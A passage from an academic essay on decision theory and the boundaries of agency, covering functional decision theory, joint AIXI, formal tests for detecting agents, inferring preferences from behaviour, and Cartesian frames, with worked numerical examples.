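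Even with a perfect account of shared algorithms, functional decision theorists would often take both boxes. A predictor that knows only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill thinks most real predictors would be more like this, and that functional decision theorists would ignore the resulting correlation. One-boxers would still get richer on average. Demski accepts that two-boxing may be right in some of these cases, but adds that the link can be partial. If a tenth of Scottish people grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they decide, a Scottish woman who was one of them might think the others' choices would change with hers, though perhaps too few would change to affect the prediction.

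### Blackmail and an unhappy father

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he found the theory unconvincing when he refereed a paper on it for a philosophy journal. One of his objections concerns blackmail. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under functional decision theory, a victim who receives the threat should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive one. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens such people 9 times in 10,000, refusing costs them $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 they would lose by paying. Under the theory, victims should pay if this error rate is above one in a thousand.

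Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who wanted only $1. The victim has already been threatened, so avoiding the threat is no longer an option. He grants that functional decision theorists would face fewer threats. But among people who have been threatened, those who pay do better, just as two-boxers do better than one-boxers when their boxes have the same contents.

Another of his cases extends the agent to a different person. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under functional decision theory he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his place stays childless and is much happier.

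A reader replied on Schwarz's blog that such cases are impossible if the predictors are perfect, because nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, and unlikely if the predictors are merely good, because few who would refuse receive one. Schwarz answered that he had always meant fallible predictors, so the cases are possible. He also couldn't see any statistical sense in which functional decision theorists do better in the case of the father. He would rather compare how theories do across many decision problems, however those problems arose, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

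Another defender argued that the victim shouldn't assume she is real, since she may be the version of herself that the blackmailer is imagining. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer is only making notes about him, but less obvious if the blackmailer is running a detailed simulation that has the same thoughts as he does.

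His more technical objection is that the agent has to suppose mathematical falsehoods. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it is different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. In ordinary logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function had a different output, the opaque box would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good theory of such suppositions their view's main drawback. They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians do this when they don't know the answer, and an agent who can predict herself may know what her function will output. Schwarz asks why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which involves no mathematical falsehood.

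Schwarz can also get the robots to cooperate by changing what they want. If each robot cares about the other's score as much as its own, it will add the two together. When the other cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. When the other defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. Cooperating is now better in both cases, so a causal decision theorist will cooperate even if each body still counts as a separate agent. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

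### Whether causal decision theory avoids the question

Causal decision theorists also have to stipulate where the agent's boundary lies, even though bodies are much easier to tell apart than algorithms. To use the theory, we have to say which event counts as the choice before we can ask what it causes. A technician who loads one program into both robots causes both of their acts, so by causal decision theory she should load one that cooperates. Spohn counts the decision itself as the choice, and takes one box. The usual theory counts the movement of one body at one time as the choice, and treats everything that movement doesn't cause as part of the environment. This stipulation is reasonable, since we have good methods for finding out what a movement causes and none as good for finding out what depends on a function.

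Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that causal decision theorists have a clearer idea of control. They argue that in a deterministic world the past allows only one act, so if it is a delusion to think that an agent can control the output of her decision function, it is equally a delusion to think that she can control her movements. They accuse causal decision theorists of imagining that an agent's act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box also imagines that her decision function tells her to. But then, if one of the robots imagines cooperating while the other defects on the same inputs, it has to imagine that they no longer run the same program, which is possible but, as the robot knows, false.

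Death in Damascus shows what may be wrong with this. Death has an appointment with a man tomorrow and has predicted perfectly where he will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If he expects to flee, he has a causal reason to stay, and if he expects to stay, he has a causal reason to flee. Someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Deciding by this coin would give him an even chance of surviving. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal decision theorist would turn it down. He believes that Death will find him, but he evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of his choice, so at least one city seems to offer an even chance or better without the coin. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory, and argue that functional decision theory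 handles them all. According to Schwarz, most causal decision theorists don't agree that their theory goes wrong in the familiar cases.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI, the ideal agent that stands outside its world, predicts only its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. Its actions are inputs that none of its hypotheses tries to explain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens if the agent treats its actions as part of the world to be predicted. They call the result joint AIXI. It has a single distribution over the whole record of actions and percepts, *h* = *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…:

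ξ(*h*) = *w*₁ν₁(*h*) + *w*₂ν₂(*h*) + …

Each ν is a hypothesis about how the record arises, and each *w* is that hypothesis's initial weight. The hypotheses include every distribution that a computer can approximate from below. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the record, works out the probability of each possible percept, and looks for the plan with the highest expected reward.

Adding the action to the record raises the weight of hypotheses that made the action likely and lowers the weight of the others. Suppose a robot of this kind gives equal weight to the hypothesis that each of the two robots cooperates with probability 0.9 and the hypothesis that each does so with probability 0.1. If it considers cooperating, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other robot cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it considers defecting,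 that probability falls to 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so the robot cooperates for evidential reasons, without having to decide whether the other robot runs the same algorithm.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which every percept copies the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next percept matching never becomes reliably high. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero, while the distribution that ordinary AIXI uses always gives that run at least a fixed positive probability.

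These action sequences are not computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because an agent like AIXI chooses in a way that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they can't assume that its predictions about itself will be correct. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter also have a partial repair. The original distribution sets aside some probability for the record stopping. Sharing this probability among the possible next symbols lets joint AIXI learn to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even against an adversary. It is an open problem whether joint AIXI can do the same when the environment involves chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

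Joint AIXI removes only part of the usual boundary between agent and world. It no longer treats its actions as coming from outside the world, but its designer still has to label odd positions in the record as actions and even positions as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter mention a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just some of the bits in the computation that makes up its universe. They doubt this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

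### Equilibria between similar agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply self-prediction to games. Each of their agents has beliefs about whole universes, which include its own policy, its environment and any other agents. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about others that resemble it. Agents may resemble one another because they came from the same source, such as two copies of one AI model, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to the same task. Meulemans and colleagues measure this resemblance by how much information the policies share.

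In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium for the robots is to defect. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents really are, so identical robots can cooperate. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given what it believes about itself, the others and how similar they are. The idea draws partly on Spohn's earlier work on equilibria in which players allow for dependence between their decisions.

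Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium if each gives some initial weight to the universe it is actually in. Under further conditions, they approach a full embedded equilibrium. The first condition is hard to meet because each agent's best policy depends on its hypotheses about the others. If one robot adds the other's policy to its list of hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The other robot must then add that new policy to its list, which may change its policy in turn. To stop this regress, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

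Their ideal agent also gives more initial weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Describing one program and adding that two robots run it takes less space than describing two unrelated programs. So the agent expects others to be somewhat similar to itself before it has met any of them.

This expectation can be wrong. Two unrelated robots might each cooperate because each believes the other would match whatever it did. Each would then see the other cooperate every time, and might never find out that it could have scored 5 by defecting. Both are choosing well given their beliefs, but not given how similar they really are.

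These robots remain separate agents, with their own actions, percepts and rewards. They can cooperate without anyone having to identify a shared algorithm, because similarity is a matter of degree and they can estimate it. But Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidential reasoning, so critics can raise the smoking lesion against it too. An agent that treats its choices as evidence about other robots may also treat a choice to smoke as evidence that it has the arterial lesion.

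## Tests that look for an agent in a system

The theorist who sets up these games stipulates that the players are agents. Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine running has no such stipulation to rely on when working out whether it is choosing badly or not choosing at all. Several groups of researchers have proposed formal tests for such cases. Each test starts from a description of a system and ends with an answer about whether it is an agent and what it is trying to achieve.

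A good test would help us judge rationality by stopping us from criticising things that have no choice, like the crowd at the stadium exit. If it found an agent inside one boundary but not inside a slightly wider one, it would also give us a reason to choose the narrower boundary. But the basic concepts are still unsettled. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found.

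### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs at each step and compares two explanations of the record. The first describes the system as a device, with a rule that maps its past inputs and outputs directly to its next output. The second describes it as an agent that has a goal and mostly does whatever serves that goal best.

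Three of Dennett's examples show the difference. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A full mechanical description of a Go program is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

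Let *x* be the recorded inputs and *y* the outputs. M_d(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the device rules give to those outputs, averaged over all the rules with a weight for how plausible each was beforehand. M_g(*y* | *x*) is the same average over goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_g(*y* | *x*) / (M_g(*y* | *x*) + M_d(*y* | *x*))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device rules depend on what is in the square ahead and on the triangle's last move. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it makes the best move towards that balloon except for some proportion of mistakes. The calculation averages over all possible proportions. The scores below are the negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better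 explanation.

| What the triangle does | Score as device | Score as agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
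| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that took 66 steps is an agent that did badly. Its route was hard to explain by any simple rule, and the goal of reaching the balloon explained it better despite the detours. So this test lets us call an agent inefficient, but only if its mistakes look random. If the triangle had a regular bias, such as always turning left at a wall, a device rule could capture it but a description in terms of goals could not.

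The triangle that changed direction is harder to judge. If the observer considers only goals that last for the whole trip, the triangle's score as an agent is 92.1, and the device explanation is preferred. The score of 30.3 comes from a version that lets the goal change along the way. Whether the triangle is judged to be a device or an agent that pursued two balloons in turn therefore depends on which goals the observer considers. The calculation also cannot distinguish one agent that changed its mind from two agents that took turns controlling the triangle, as the players may have done on the chess account.

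The answer also depends on the range of rules and goals that the observer considers. In the most general version, every computer program is a possible device, and shorter programs get more weight. Some of these programs contain a planner, so we can also describe any agent as a device by including the planner in the device's program. This lengthens the description by a fixed amount, which limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs as well. But then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty applies to planning done by a device and not to planning done by an agent. To correct this, they suggest giving less weight to goals too. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

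They also assume "a clearly identified system", with given inputs and outputs, and this assumption affects the result even when the triangle runs in circles. Suppose we don't count the device's own last move as an input. If the triangle circles in open space, the square ahead is always empty, so a device rule can predict only that each direction comes up about a quarter of the time. Under Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, the score then rises from 18 to about 38, slightly worse than the agent's 37.5. This change in what counts as input alone raises the probability that the triangle is an agent from almost zero to nearly 0.6.

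### States that work as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine how a system works internally instead of comparing predictions. They start from a complete description of a machine: its internal states, how each input changes its state, and which output goes with each state. They then ask whether we can interpret the states as beliefs about some decision problem.

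A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It has hidden states, actions that may change them, signals that carry information about them, and rewards. An interpretation of a machine assigns to each of its states a set of credences about the hidden state. When a signal moves the machine from one state to another, the new credences must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives, and the machine's output must always be the best action given its credences. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation that meets both conditions.

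Suppose the machine is in state *m*, does *a*, receives signal *i* and moves to state *m*′. The first condition, called consistency, requires for every hidden state *h* that

credence in *h* at *m*′ = P(*h* and *i*, given the credences at *m* and action *a*) / P(*i*, given the same)

In an example with two hidden states, a coin is under a red cup or a blue cup and stays there. At each step a machine receives a signal, "red" or "blue", which is correct 80% of the time. It then points to a cup and earns 1 if the coin is there, but gets no feedback on what it earned. A counter inside the machine goes up by one for each red signal and down by one for each blue signal. The machine points to the blue cup if the count is below zero and to the red cup otherwise.

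We can read a count of *n* as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the coin is under the red cup. A count of 0 is then a credence of 0.5, a count of 1 is 0.8, a count of 2 is about 0.94 and a count of 3 is about 0.98. If the count is 1 and a red signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

which is what a count of 2 stands for. The same holds at every count, and the machine always points to a cup that is at least as likely as the other to hold the coin. So it meets both conditions.

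The credences have to be consistent, but they needn't be correct. There may be no coin, and the signals may be noise. Biehl and Virgo consider only the machine, not its surroundings, so a machine with a mistaken picture of the world can still reason perfectly. The machine also has more than one possible interpretation. We could say that it takes the signals to be right 90% of the time, with odds of 9ⁿ to 1, or that it takes them to be wrong 80% of the time and wants to point to the empty cup.

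A machine with less memory might have a counter that stops at 2 and −2. If the count is 2 and another red signal arrives, the count stays at 2. The credence should rise from 0.94 to 0.98, but the state hasn't changed and can stand for only one credence, so the machine fails the consistency condition. Its limited memory also affects what it does. After four red signals followed by three blue ones, its count is −1, so it points to the blue cup, although the red cup is still the better bet.

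Biehl and Virgo's definition rules out the natural description of this machine, which is that it is trying to find the coin and sometimes gets it wrong because it forgets. For any given decision problem, a machine either updates and acts perfectly or is not an agent solving that problem, so no agent is ever irrational. Biehl and Virgo don't claim this is true of agents in general. They chose exact updating and optimal action to be precise, and expect other choices to lead to other definitions.

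We can make the simpler machine count as rational by changing the problem. The new world has five hidden positions. Each signal moves the position exactly as it moves the machine's counter, and the reward goes to whoever points as the machine does. The simpler machine tracks this world perfectly and always earns the reward. But this replaces a forgetful agent with a flawless one that has an odd goal, and we still have no way to describe a mistake.

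### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems that an observer knows only by their outward behaviour. They ask whether that behaviour is the best way to reach some goal in some imagined environment, and they count a goal as reached if a certain event happens at least once. They show that every system can be interpreted this way, though the interpretation may be trivial.

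A goal and an environment can make a behaviour the only optimal one if the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance, and only then. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which the slightest departure from it makes success impossible. A partly random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so are the behaviours it mixes, and the goal therefore doesn't single it out.

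McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. An observer can't pick out agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, because that is not special to agents. The challenge doesn't refute a comparison based on simplicity, because a goal such as "do exactly this or lose everything" has to contain the whole behaviour. It is therefore no shorter than a device rule, and the observer gains nothing by using it. McGregor and colleagues agree that such readings are rarely useful. Their framework has no way to rank better and worse readings, which they regard as a crucial gap.

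Their work also shows how easily an observer can mistake a reasonable aim for a faulty belief. Suppose an injured hiker has radioed for help. The radio works with probability 0.9, but she can't hear a reply. She has time either to call again or to light a flare. If the radio works, only a second call would get another message through, and if it is broken, only the flare will help. She wants at least one message to get through, so she should light the flare, because if the radio works, her first call has already succeeded.

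Someone who sees the flare might conclude that the hiker is certain the radio is broken, which would be unreasonable on her evidence. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always interpret an agent of this kind in this way, by treating it as if it updated both on its observations and on not having succeeded yet, a process they call value-laden filtering. But we can also interpret the hiker as having the ordinary credence of 0.9 and a goal in which only the first success counts. As with Aronowitz's diner, her choices fit both accounts, and only the first makes her look unreasonable.

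McGregor and colleagues allow for imperfect agents by requiring a system only to be the best in a limited class, such as machines with little memory. The simpler cup-pointing machine might then be rational for a machine with five states. We would still have to decide which limits to excuse, as Russell and Subramanian do when they fix the hardware and judge the program. Under some limits, behaviour also no longer matches belief in the usual way. The best plan for the absent-minded driver involves chance, and McGregor and colleagues find no interpretation of it in which his attitudes update by value-laden filtering.

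### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe as well as a valve would, even though "it wants to reduce the flow" fits the rock's behaviour perfectly. The paper points out that the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price.

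Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese when it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left:

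0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. So it should go right. Now the experimenter changes one condition at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

| | Success if it tries to go right | Success if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
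| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to going left after either change. If a mechanism pushes the mouse right regardless, it will keep going right.

Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only because of the cheese. If its movements no longer affect anything, it stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, which shows that it had been responding for the sake of its movements' effects. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into a procedure that starts with a list of variables and experiments on how each depends on the others. The result is a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as goals, and groups them by agent.

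This approach avoids two problems that Kenton and colleagues find in comparing agents with devices. The comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it can wrongly classify the rock as an agent. It also requires a fairly long record of behavior. If a system makes only one choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be, so a description in terms of a goal could not be shorter.

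A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually fails once its training is over, because it no longer adapts, while the program together with its training process passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also makes the agent whose rationality we judge much larger. If a thermostat makes a cold room colder, the agent we can criticise includes its designers, who may no longer be involved with it.

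The basic idea leaves some room for clumsy agents, such as a mouse that needs a hundred trials to notice that the cheese has moved but eventually changes its policy. However, Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure gives the right diagram assumes that every agent makes the best choice in every situation. And if a woman keeps looking for her keys in a drawer that she emptied last year, her search doesn't respond to what it can achieve, so the test wouldn't count it as a decision. People often call someone irrational for this kind of failure to adapt.

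Others have taken up the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of functional agency on it.

### What the tests need in advance

These methods start from different information and produce different answers, but each needs some part of the boundary beforehand:

| | What goes in | What comes out | What is already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs | A probability that the system is an agent | The system, its inputs and its outputs |
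| Biehl and Virgo | The machine's inner workings and a decision problem | Whether the machine solves that problem | The machine, its inputs and its outputs |
| McGregor and colleagues | How the system would respond to any inputs | All the goals and environments that fit | The system, its inputs and its outputs |
| Kenton and colleagues | A list of variables and the results of experiments on them | A diagram of decisions, goals and agents | The variables |

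Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that somebody first has to pick the machine out from the rest of the universe, and mention other work that tries to do this. For the bottle-sorting machine, the choice of boundary determines whether the fault lies in the lens or in the machine's beliefs, but neither choice makes the machine irrational. If the lens belongs to the environment, the program always receives the same murky picture. We can interpret it as having a credence of 0.5 that each bottle is green, which makes using the tray optimal. If the lens belongs to the machine, the input is green or brown light. We can then interpret the machine as believing that the colour of the light has nothing to do with the colour of the bottle. That belief is absurd, but the machine still passes because its beliefs needn't be correct.

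We can't settle which boundary is right by trying every one and keeping the one with the highest probability of an agent. The sorting machine and its program have different inputs, so each probability depends on how well we can explain a different record. Both probabilities might be high, in which case we would have found two agents, one inside the other.

Experiments on variables don't remove the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the blueprint is a decision again, but the goal is a certain kind of thermometer. They conclude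 that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, much as Abel and colleagues later argued about agency in general.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model of the system is. In a common design for learning programs, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this design, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. In a coarser model, they find one agent, whose goal is the reward. Suppose the critic overrates a harmful action and the actor takes it. The single agent in the coarse model chose badly, but in the detailed model the actor did what it should and the fault lies with the critic's estimate.

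Shared goals cause another problem. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that wants whatever a person wants but has to learn what that is by watching. Their procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it treats the person and the robot as a single agent. They call this an error and suggest that looking at which decisions can draw on the same memories might help. Anyone who accepts rational unity as the criterion may be less sure it is one. The procedure also assumes that decisions with entirely separate goals belong to separate agents, because no experiment could show otherwise. It would presumably count Rovane's schoolgirl, who reasons one way at home and another at school, as two agents.

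### Telling aims from mistakes

Even once we have settled the agent's boundary, we need to know what the agent wants before we can say that it has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer this from behaviour. They represent a person by a reward function R, which specifies what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is π = *p*(R). An observer who knows π completely still has to split it into *p* and R.

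Regret measures a mistake as the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the person's own policy earns. If the person wants nothing, the reward function R is zero everywhere and both amounts are zero. Every behaviour is then optimal, so nothing the person does can be irrational.

This matters because a zero reward fits any behaviour, as long as the planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. The same is true of other strange combinations. Omar, who judged that he should catch his train and stayed in bed, could have any of these:

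| What Omar wants | How he turns it into action | His mistake |
|---|---|---|
| To catch the train | Sensibly, except when the bed is warm | He stayed in bed |
| Nothing | He does what he does, whatever he wants | None |
| To do exactly what he does | He always picks the best act | None |
| Not to do what he does | He always picks the worst act | Everything |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching Omar for longer won't help. Most people would say the first is obviously the simplest, and scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

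The strange explanations score very well on this measure. A few more instructions can turn any program that predicts what Omar does into one of the last three rows, for example by adding "and he wants nothing" or defining a reward of 1 for whatever the program predicts. So none of these explanations can be much longer than the shortest possible one. The sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that Omar wants to miss the train and his planner pursues the opposite of whatever he wants, except when the bed is warm. The two reversals cancel out, so this version predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple.

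Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the strange ones. They argue that it would have to include a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, for instance, thinking of irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer people's aims from their behaviour.

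These arguments are weaker than the rest. They show that a sensible explanation of Omar would be long, but so would any complete explanation of a human being. The shortest program that behaves like Omar might well compute his behavior from his aims and biases. The strange explanations are built from that program, so they would then be slightly longer than it. The argument also seems to undermine explanations in physics. We could explain everything that has ever happened by laws that list it all, or by laws that do nothing and initial conditions that contain it all, yet physicists don't usually give up on simplicity for that reason.

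But physicists can often do without a unique division between laws and initial conditions, because different divisions can give the same predictions, whereas we can't judge Omar without separating his aims from his mistakes. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a forum post about this result, similarly distinguishes Dennett's stance, which is for predicting what someone will do, from a stance for finding out what people want in order to satisfy them. Success at prediction doesn't guarantee success at finding out what people want. The mirror image is also a problem, whether or not the conjecture is true. A strict preference for the shortest program might favour the version without the two minus signs, but a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding whether Omar wanted to catch his train.

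Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. We suppose that Omar wanted to catch the train partly because he set an alarm, and partly because that is the sort of thing people want.

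Later work reduces the problem of the empty goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of whether something is an agent with a question about how far a given goal helps to predict it. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that reaches that level. They then find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract how well a random guess would do. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best of the policies also goes towards it 80% of the time, so the measure is

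(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. Every mouse also scores 0 for a goal whose reward is always zero. Every behaviour is optimal for that goal, so it doesn't help predict what the mouse will do.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 on this measure, because the goal of getting cheese predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest counting the score as negative when the mouse does worse than chance. The modeller still has to choose which variable might be the decision and which might be the goal. To judge rationality, we also need to tell mistakes apart from different goals, and the score doesn't do this. A mouse that scores 0.19 may want the cheese and make a mistake a fifth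 of the time, or it may want something else that usually lies in the same direction and never make a mistake.

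## Evaluating without a fixed boundary

People may call behaviour rational or irrational to predict what an agent will do, measure how well it is doing, advise it, or criticise what it has done. Hedden would let these purposes decide which agent to talk about, but some of them may not require us to pick out an agent. For example, we can measure how well a garden is growing without saying who or what is growing it. Advice, however, has to reach somebody who can take it.

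### Many frames for the same worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the line between agent and environment as one of many ways of dividing up the same possible worlds. A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a function that maps each option *a* and environment *e* to the resulting world *a* · *e*. It includes a boundary and a set of options but, unlike a frame in Abel and colleagues' sense, no goals.

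The standard example comes from Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). A woman either takes an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or stays sunny:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

Garrabrant defines the agent's powers using the rows and columns of such a table. Let S be any set of worlds, such as those in which the woman stays dry.

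- The agent can ensure S if some option leads to S in every environment. In symbols, there is an *a* in A such that *a* · *e* is in S for every *e* in E.
- The agent can prevent S if some option leads outside S in every environment.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- The agent can observe S if, for any two of its options, it has an option that gives the same result as the first whenever the world is in S and the same result as the second whenever it isn't.

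The woman controls whether she has the umbrella. She can ensure that she stays dry by taking it, but she can't prevent this, because the sun may shine if she leaves it at home. She can't observe the rain, because she has no option of taking the umbrella if it rains and leaving it otherwise. If she can look out of the window first, she can observe the rain, because she gains the options of taking the umbrella only in rain and taking it only in sun.

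We can also redraw the boundary. If we count the weather as part of the agent, the agent has four options, one for each world, so its choice alone determines which world occurs. If we instead move the woman's choice into the environment, the agent has only one option and no influence over the outcome.

| What counts as the agent | Whether she has the umbrella | Whether it suits the weather | Whether it rains |
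|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, before she looks outside | Controls | Neither | Neither |
| The woman, if she can look outside first | Controls | Controls | Observes |
| The woman and the weather together | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| A bystander | Observes | Observes | Observes |

The bystander observes everything only in a technical sense. It has one option, so it can always "do this if it rains and the same if it doesn't."

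Nothing in the table is both controlled and observed. Garrabrant (2020), in a talk called *Cartesian Frames*, proves that the same is true of any frame with at least one possible environment. If the woman could both control and observe whether she has the umbrella, she could choose to take it exactly when she doesn't take it, which is impossible. So in any one such frame, we can criticize the agent for ignoring the rain or for causing it, but not for both.

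Small changes to the boundary often make no difference. We can treat the woman's output as the movement of her arm or as the umbrella in her hand, and either way she controls whether she has the umbrella. Garrabrant hopes the theory will help separate features of agency that stay the same under such changes from those that don't. Jiang similarly looks for quantities in reinforcement learning that don't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

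The level of detail matters too. If we describe the worlds only by whether she gets wet or stays dry, always taking the umbrella keeps her dry, and so does taking it only in rain. Never taking it and taking it only in sun both leave her wet in rain and dry in sun. If we count options with the same results as one, the woman at the window has the same two options as the woman who hasn't looked. So "you should have looked outside" is a fair criticism only if something besides staying dry matters, such as the nuisance of carrying an umbrella in the sun.

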